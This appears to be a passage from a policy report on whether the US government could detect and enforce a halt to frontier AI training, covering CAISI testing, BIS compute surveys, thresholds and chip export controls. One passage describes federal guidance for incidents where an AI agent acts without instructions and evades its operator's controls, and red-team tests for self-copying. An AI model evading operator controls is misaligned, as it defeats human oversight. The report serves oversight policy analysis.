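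Under one clause, nothing in the testing section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* finds a stark contradiction between this promise and the export order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic ten days later. The contradiction is political rather than legal, because the clause only prevents officials from using the testing section as their authority for a license. Another section preserves every power that agencies already hold by statute, including export controls. A future president who wanted to license training under another law would therefore not have to repeal the June 2 order first.

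### How the order has worked since June

The system had its first known effect on a release before the agencies had finished designing it. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch. At their request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

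So a request alone delayed a leading model for about 12 days. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline, and it had reason to expect to launch soon. Neither condition would hold in a halt of several years. The company statements the think tank quotes also don't explain what worried officials or what reassured them.

Fortune (2026) reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. The White House would show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), although the order makes only the benchmark and its threshold secret. An official defended withholding the details in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026): "Just because things are unclassified that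 doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." As of 13 October, the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

One gap that became public is the framework's exemption for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told the companies about the exemption but said they might extend the framework to cover these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In a halt, review before release would matter most for these models, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

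"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He didn't say which companies were taking part. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. This is possible because companies and officials are learning to share unreleased models securely, which a mandatory system would also require.

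### The center's condition

CAISI's role shrank as the NSA's grew. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The White House had also made the center take down its announcement of the May agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute over responsibilities. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI argued for preserving the center's role.

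In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish where possible and work alongside the NSA. He argued that the center's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The agencies completed the framework in August, which should have removed the stated reason for not publishing, but in November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center had still not resumed publishing its research.

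The center's $10 million budget is small for the job. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the budget covers 40 people and leaves nothing for renting chips to run models.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Raman, the director of NIST, the center's parent institute, has since run both.

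In October CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By then the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The center's staff are still producing guidance and tests. In October the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions and gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov summarizes them as advising developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before letting it resume, and notify the government. Around the same time, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test built with the center. It has 600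 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and it assesses how much a model would help a novice. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Congress may write the center into law. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*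 (2026) reports that the committee's chairman also wants more money. An authorization only permits later spending. Both chambers must pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, or its supporters will have to start again.

### What a halt would ask of it

A halt would start with a decision that some level of capability is too dangerous to reach. CAISI's staff can measure how capable a model is, and they did so carefully in the V4 Pro report, but a president couldn't use a rating of 1260 to decide whether to stop anything. An overall rating can also hide the one ability that matters, since V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics exam but scored less than half as well at hacking. DualChem comes closer to measuring danger, but someone still has to work out how a score of 67% translates into a novice's chance of making a chemical weapon.

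Access is a bigger obstacle than skill. Officials see a model in the last weeks before release, when its developer has probably finished most of the training that a halt would aim to prevent. To stop a training run partway through, they would need to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They would also need access to models that companies use internally and never plan to release. Developers could agree to provide this access, but the June 2 order doesn't call for it. Without it, the center could still use its trend lines to forecast when models will cross a given level, but that would be weaker evidence than a test.

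The center would also have to judge models close to a legal limit. In its own results, GPT-5.4 mini's rating could plausibly be from 703 to 795, and V4 Pro's from 772 to 828. If a law banned models rated above 775, the center could not say with confidence whether it had banned either one. The result also depends on how testers run a model. The center says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would likely contest those choices.

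The Atlantic Council's preference for a civilian tester makes the most sense here. CAISI has published its formula, error margins and choice of tests while keeping some questions secret, so outsiders can criticize the method but can't train a model on the answers. The NSA's benchmark would give a judge little to review, yet the current order still gives the ruling to the NSA. If a halt had to survive in court, it would be better for CAISI to decide the borderline cases and for the NSA to serve as an expert on hacking.

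The center is least prepared to check that AI training has not resumed after a halt. Its staff test models, but they have no right to enter a data center or demand records that could reveal a hidden training run. The NSA has far greater technical resources, but American law directs its surveillance mainly at foreign targets, so it couldn't simply monitor data centers in the United States.

The center could still catch some cheating after the fact. It rated V4 Pro without help from DeepSeek, and it could rate every new public model the same way during a halt. A product that scored far above anything its developer had before the halt would justify an investigation. This method would miss a developer that kept its new model private. It would also raise false alarms, since developers can improve an old model with better supporting software, without a new training run.

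The October guidance comes closest to verifying a stop, because it calls for developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before restarting it. But developers confirm this themselves and face no consequences if they skip the step.

### Whether closeness to the White House helps

CNA reports that a White House official defended the plan to move the center's leaders, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The argument has some merit, because CAISI's findings matter only if they reach somebody with the power to stop a model. Staff who brief the president's advisers every week might get officials to act on a warning faster than staff at a measurement institute could.

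The record so far is discouraging. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center in about April 2026, so the arrangement has had most of a year to produce results. In that time the center has lost two directors and its permission to publish, and the June 2 order did not name it. But it shared the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, and Reuters reports that it plays some part in the framework, so its closeness to Kratsios and Cairncross may have kept it involved.

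Independence from the White House would be useful to the center whether or not the president wanted a halt. The risk that White House staff will suppress a finding of danger is most serious under a president who opposes one. Under a president who wanted a halt, close ties to the White House would speed up the first order but weaken it in court, since any company that received one could tell a judge that the president's own staff had produced the evidence.

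Congress could partly combine the two. It could leave the center's leaders near the president and require them to send any finding of danger to the relevant committees on the same day they send it to him, in classified form if necessary.

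## Whether the government could know who is training large models

CAISI can test a model that a developer hands over, but its staff cannot find a training run that nobody has told them about. For about a year, from January 2024 until Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, BIS, another part of the Commerce Department, could require developers to report their largest training runs. BIS still uses the statute behind that requirement on other industries.

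### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It set the initial reporting thresholds at 10^26 training operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who built, bought or held a cluster of chips capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power.

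Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held each model's weights, and explain how they protected both from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous flaws and abilities. These tests covered help with biological weapons, hacking, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The training plans and cluster locations would be the most useful for enforcing a halt, because officials would know from them whom to call and where to send an inspector.

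The legal basis was section 705 of the DPA, and BIS sent the first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their safety tests. BIS would therefore have struggled to compare their answers about danger, though dates, locations and chip counts are easier to compare.

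In September 2024 BIS proposed making the survey a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it planned a training run or cluster above the thresholds within the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 more to fix an incomplete answer and 7 to clarify one. The proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies but did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

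BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying. Winter and Bullock describe about five companies sending occasional emails, but the work would have been greater than that suggests because each email would have led to a questionnaire. If five companies split the work equally, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one employee's time, which is a negligible cost for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

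Quarterly reports would be too slow for a halt, though. A company that decided on a new training run just after its 15 April notice could have waited until 15 July to report it, and its answers to BIS's questions would have been due in mid-August. A 100-day run that started on 20 April would have ended on 29 July, before those answers were due.

BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as a proposal that never became final. The proposed text cites Biden's order as part of its authority, so BIS would have to rewrite that citation before proposing the rule again.

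### Foreigners who rent American chips

A developer can rent chips by the hour from cloud companies instead of owning them. Biden's order dealt with foreign customers separately, under IEEPA, the emergency powers law. Cloud companies would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities and record their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

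The order's initial threshold for these reports had a large gap. A training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center. A foreign customer could have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster, over a longer period, without triggering a report.

Commerce had drafted a rule for cloud companies by late January 2024 but had not made it final when Biden left office. The reports on foreign training runs lost their presidential backing when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks were also based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in the last days of his first term and which the revocation did not affect. Even a final rule would have been of limited use for a halt, because it covered only foreign customers and would have produced no records of American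 companies renting the same chips.

### What the thresholds mean in chips

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. In practice, chips are idle much of the time until data or results from other chips arrive. At 40% of peak speed, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time.

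Renting the chips for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. Few organizations could pay that, and fewer could do so unnoticed.

The cluster threshold is much higher. A cluster would need 100,000 H100s at that speed to reach 10^20 operations a second, so the owner of the 29,000 chips in the example would not have had to report them as a cluster. The developer would still have had to report the run. A cluster at the threshold could finish a 10^26 run in 29 days at 40% of peak speed, which leaves an enforcer little time to find the run.

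Training a biological model at the threshold of 10^23 operations would take 29 chips running for 100 days. A university laboratory or a small company with a cloud account could do that. BIS left these models out of its proposed rule and planned a separate survey for them. Such a run would be very hard to detect from the outside, whatever the reporting rules, because 29 chips fit in four servers.

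The proposed rule also did not specify whether to add together the computing power used in different stages of training. Developers now often train a model in stages, first on large amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. BIS's definition of training covered both stages, but its text referred to a training run, while Biden's order referred to the computing power used to train a model. A company could have argued that two runs of 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model each fell below the threshold.

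### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If better methods, data and model designs halve the compute needed for a given capability every h months, a capability that first took C operations will take C × 2^(−t/h) operations after t months. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that h was about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would make h about six months.

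The table applies these estimates to a capability that took 10^26 operations three years ago, roughly when Biden signed the order.

| Time for the necessary compute to halve | Operations needed three years later | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 4,900 |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | about 1,300 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | about 450 |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | about 200 |

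The table probably overstates what a small developer can do, because some of the improvements work best in very large runs. The Epoch estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which only imperfectly indicates whether they can do anything dangerous. But even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold would be about six times too high within three years.

This is a smaller problem at the start of a halt, because the leading developers keep using more compute as well as using it better, so a threshold of 10^26 would still cover them. When BIS published its proposal, it said the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and leading developers have since passed it. A fixed threshold increasingly misses developers a few years behind, who can reproduce an older frontier model on a modest number of chips. The longer a halt lasted, the more of these developers there would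 be.

A government could respond by lowering the threshold, and Biden's order told the commerce secretary to update it regularly. But BIS would then need reports from many more organizations. A threshold of 4.4 × 10^24 operations would apply to anyone training a model on 1,300 H100s for 100 days, rather than to 15 large companies that BIS could name in advance. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation to using computing thresholds at all.

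Compute thresholds have nonetheless survived elsewhere in federal policy. *DPA Updates*, a 2025 presentation by Noel, Youssef and colleagues at BIS, describes limits on American investment in Chinese AI that took effect in January 2025. Investors must notify the government about investments in AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. They may not invest in systems trained with 10^25 or more, or 10^24 or more for systems trained on biological data. These rules do not cover training in the United States, but they show that the current administration accepts compute as a way to measure AI.

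### Restarting the survey

BIS and the Pentagon started a new survey under section 705 on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), it covers about 500 companies in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The questions deal with capital spending, machine use, supplies and software. A compute survey would include similar questions about chips.

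The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted in August that most DPA powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The November survey therefore indicates that officials still consider section 705 usable.

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president demand reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect "premises or property". BIS mostly uses these powers for questionnaires, but on paper, unlike CAISI, it also has a right to enter a data center when the inspection serves the purposes of the act.

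According to *Industrial Base Surveys*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), everyone who receives a survey must answer it fully by the deadline. Recipients cannot withhold information because of a private confidentiality agreement, or give totals when BIS asked for specifics. Extensions usually last no more than two weeks. BIS can also survey an industry's suppliers and customers. It could ask Nvidia who bought chips and cloud companies who rented them, then compare the answers with what developers reported, so a developer could hide a training run only if all those companies lied too.

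BIS can exempt companies that have been in business for less than a year, which could be a problem because AI companies can raise billions of dollars within months of being founded. The exemption is optional, so BIS could refuse to grant it in a compute survey.

The commerce secretary could legally restart reporting without a new statute or executive order, because BIS already has survey powers through Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. BIS could reuse its 2024 questions and possibly the general clearance it used then from the White House budget office. Federal law doesn't allow penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks a valid clearance. Requiring reports every quarter would take longer, since BIS would have to propose a rule again and consider comments.

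Staffing may be the bigger constraint. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports significant personnel turnover at BIS and slower processing of export licenses. A separate BIS office runs the surveys. It has just sent one to 500 companies, so it could probably handle a few dozen AI developers and cloud companies, but it would need people who know how AI models are trained to read the answers critically.

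### What companies could contest

A company's strongest objection would be to the survey's purpose. Section 705 allows the government to collect information to administer or enforce the DPA, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. BIS's 2024 proposal fits that description reasonably well. BIS argued that the military would depend on AI models, that the models therefore had to be reliable and secure, and that the government had to prepare for enemies using them. Much of that reasoning was about getting more and better AI for defense.

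If officials used the same survey to find out whom to shut down, companies could argue that the study was a pretext. The government could answer this better if it had already issued an order under another part of the DPA, because checking compliance with that order would count as enforcing the act. Otherwise it could describe the survey as a study of dangerous capabilities, as BIS partly did in 2024, but a judge would have to accept the connection to defense.

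The law also requires officials to define a survey's scope beforehand and to confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. What developers tell the NSA during voluntary testing probably would not be adequate, though developers might argue otherwise, because the testing covers finished or nearly finished models and the survey would cover training. Physical inspections would face more resistance, since under the Fourth Amendment a business can usually ask a judge to review a demand to inspect its premises before complying.

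The penalties in section 705 are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An executive may take the prison term more seriously than the company takes the fine. Lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison under another statute. But if a company refuses to answer, BIS has to issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it, which gives the company time.

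This was less of a problem in 2024, when developers gave up little by reporting. During a halt, an honest answer could end a training run that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The additive-manufacturing survey doesn't show how companies behave under that kind of pressure. *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, a trade-press commentary, predicts that companies will cooperate, some of them nervously, because many depend on Pentagon business. AI developers have many more customers outside the government.

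### Other ways of finding out

State laws would give federal officials some of the same information. California's law on frontier developers uses the 10^26 threshold. It requires the largest companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which federal testing mostly misses. But it doesn't require a developer to announce a training run or say where the chips are, so its disclosures are more useful for assessing danger than for finding developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incidents, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up similar rules.

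The European Union's AI Act comes closer to creating a register of training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer that wants to sell such a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. European officials may therefore learn of some American models before the US government does. But they have no general duty to share what companies tell them in confidence, and a developer that doesn't intend to offer a model in Europe has little reason to notify the Commission.

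Chip sales are harder to hide than training plans. A few companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips, and most of these chips go to a small number of cloud companies, server makers and developers. Sales records would give BIS a rough upper limit on how much training each buyer could do. Export records are less useful, because a company doesn't need an export license to sell chips to an American buyer. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) describes a January 2025 interim rule with new reporting on chips for some higher-risk customers, but that is an export rule too. Ordinary sales records would also miss the many chips that Google designs and uses itself.

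Even a perfect list of chips would not show how they were being used. An operator can use the same data center to train a new model at night and answer customers' questions during the day. To tell the difference, an inspector would need the operator's usage records or some technical means of monitoring the chips.

Electricity use could also help the government find large training sites. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 29,000 chips in the example need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Utilities know about loads of that size years ahead because somebody has to build the connection. Epoch AI already uses public permits and satellite images of cooling equipment and substations to estimate the capacity of large AI sites.

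Training can also show up in a site's power use. Thousands of chips training a model tend to compute and then pause to exchange results at the same moments, so their power use jumps up and down, while the power used to serve customers changes more gradually through the day. An operator can hide the jumps with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work. A 40-megawatt run is also easy to miss inside a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts. A run on 1,300 chips draws under two megawatts, about what a small factory might use, and satellite photographs would be little help in finding it.

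### The first day of a halt, and three months later

On the first day of a halt, a president could identify the leading developers without a survey and order or persuade them to stop. Officials would know where most of the largest data centers were and which models developers had submitted for voluntary testing. They would not reliably know which training runs were under way, how close each was to finishing, or which chips it was using. BIS may still have the answers to its 2024 survey, but those are almost three years old.

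It is much less certain that officials would know about a company just behind the leaders that was renting chips from several cloud providers. It might not sell a model in Europe or have enough revenue to fall under California's strictest rules. Its chip suppliers and landlords would know it existed, but the federal government might not have asked them.

How much the government knew after three months would depend mostly on when BIS sent the letters. If BIS had a questionnaire ready and sent it within two weeks, it could give companies 30 days to answer, a two-week extension and two weeks to correct mistakes, and still have the answers by about day 72. That would leave a little time to compare the answers with sales, cloud and electricity records before the end of the third month. At the pace of 2024, BIS would send the letters on day 88 and would have learned almost nothing from them after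 three months.

Even on the faster schedule, BIS would have good information only about companies that answered honestly or whose suppliers revealed them. A court fight with a company that refused to answer could easily last longer than three months. In three months, a developer with 29,000 H100s could come close to finishing a 10^26 run started on the first day, and one with 100,000 could finish three. The easiest way to shorten the delay is to prepare the survey in advance, including the list of chip sellers and cloud companies that should receive it. BIS could do that under its existing powers before anyone decided on a halt.

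## Whether chip export controls could limit computing power

The government could learn who holds AI chips from a BIS survey. BIS also uses export controls to decide who can buy more of them, at least outside the United States. Officials use these controls constantly, so the controls' record is a fair test of whether a federal agency could limit computing power.

### From a performance score to a license

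ECRA gives the president power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. The act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally rely on to challenge federal rules. BIS can therefore put a rule into force on the day of publication and ask for comments afterwards.

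BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips to control. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a chipmaker can't change the score by quoting the 8-bit speed instead. The strictest controls on data-center chips start at a TPP of 4,800. BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area, which lets it control small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine.

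According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters need a license to ship these chips to any buyer in about 45 countries. They also need one to ship anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A shipment to a Chinese company in Norway, for example, requires a license. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial.

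The Entity List covers specific companies. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments decide which ones to add, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. Exporters need a license to send a listed company any item the regulations cover, and BIS usually refuses. It granted only 16 new licenses for exports to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

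Controls on American-made goods alone would achieve little, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip falls under American law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment based on them. Every leading chip factory uses such equipment. A controlled chip also stays under American law after a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods and added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

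### Fewer than 200 agents

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, as Torres reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The 2027 request is for 1,077 positions. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 and found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

It includes money for 290 more special agents, who investigate violations. BIS has fewer than 200 now, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 25 export control officers, who work at embassies and check what happened to goods after delivery. The administration wants more than 65 of these officers. The two overseas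 figures may differ because some posts are vacant or because the sources count differently.

In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks on the use of exported goods in 73 countries. The 25 embassy officers did about 88% of them, or about 65 each, spread over every kind of controlled good. BIS would need far more people to count AI chips in foreign data centers regularly.

The agency has become tougher on companies. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials exceeded BIS's annual budget. But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

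The Commerce Department has also assigned BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, usually three or four at a time. The department acknowledged the assignments and attributed them to threats against him. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including semiconductor experts. Congress had not approved the additional agents by late November, RedState reports.

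### Turning the controls toward a halt

The case for reusing export controls starts with the small number of companies that make AI chips. Nvidia, AMD and a few cloud companies design nearly all the advanced ones outside China. TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. BIS already has legal authority over each of these companies. It could stop shipments abroad without a new statute by sending each supplier an "is informed" letter and refusing licenses.

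Export controls would lead to smuggling, so BIS would also need to know where chips went after delivery. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds can be at most 100 × t kilometers away. A reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can only delay its reply. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

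Developers might rent chips they could not buy, so BIS would also need control over rented computing. It claimed some of that control in November 2026. It would also need allies' cooperation, because its few officers abroad depend on local authorities for access and information. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an encouraging promise by Malaysia's trade minister that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing. Allies might accept such pressure more readily if American developers were stopping too.

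Even a complete stop to new chips would be more like a slowdown than a halt, because developers would keep their existing chips and continue improving their methods. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, developers could do in a year with the same chips what would take 2.8 times as many today. The stop would still prevent the much faster growth that comes from having both better methods and more chips.

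### The chips already in the United States

The main limit on this plan is that buying and running chips within the United States needs no license. ECRA covers exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports"), and changes of user or use within a foreign country ("in-country transfers"). An American company that installs a chip in Texas and trains a model on it does none of these things. The act also covers the release of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, and the Commerce Department used this provision to apply the act to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

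Most of the relevant chips are in the United States. In January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organization RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that most large AI systems were there. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, with China second at about 15%. Its list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the true share could be quite different. Companies have also built a great deal since then.

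An export ban could even help American developers, because Nvidia would have more chips to sell them. The GAIN AI Act was meant to have this effect by giving American companies first claim on Nvidia's chips, ahead of buyers in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress dropped the act from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

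BIS may have an indirect way to limit domestic supply. Many of the chips in American data centers are made in Taiwanese factories, then sent to other companies there for packaging and testing. Because those transfers happen abroad, BIS could in principle require a license for them. Since November it has required one, regardless of destination, when a factory or packager ships an advanced data-center chip for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. If BIS extended that requirement to every designer and then refused licenses, it might be able to cut off new chips for American buyers too. No administration has tried this, and a court might well decide that Congress did not intend export law to be used to ration chips to American companies.

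The president can also restrict imports under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, after BIS investigates whether they threaten national security. The White House invoked that section for semiconductors in January 2026, citing dependence on foreign suppliers. Using it for a halt would require a different argument, since the stated aim has been to make more chips in the United States. Neither export controls nor import restrictions would affect the chips that developers already have, which a halt would need to deal with first.

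### Two reversals of policy

A week before Biden left office, BIS made its most ambitious attempt to manage computing power worldwide. Its AI diffusion rule allowed unlimited exports to 18 allies, unless the buyer had a parent company in a restricted country. Applications to export to Macau and 23 arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A country could get up to twice as much by making security commitments to the United States.

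The rule would also have required developers to get a license before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless an exception applied. The same control would have covered closed models that foreign companies trained on certain chips under American jurisdiction, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. It would have put a compute threshold for models into a binding rule and given BIS a reason to ask how developers had trained them, though it would not have stopped anyone from training a model in the United States.

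Companies had until May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally repealed it, including the control on weights. A future administration could reuse the text but would have to issue the control again.

Licensing of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, also changed with the president's wishes. Trump approved sales of the chip to China in December 2025 under a plan that included a 25% fee for the US government. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

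Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The total covers Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

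If all 879,000 chips had arrived and run at 40% of the H100's peak speed, Chinese companies could have completed about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each in 100 days. After a change in review policy, BIS approved that much computing power in less than six months, and a president could cut off exports just as fast.

The release of these figures is more encouraging for the prospects of enforcing a halt. Representative Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, used a power in ECRA to bypass the administration and publish the license records. The records list buyers and quantities, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. A government enforcing a halt would want similar records for domestic sales.

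### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, has been under investigation since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. The company says its business is lawful. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a government statement in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the handover came after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the Commerce agents, though a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

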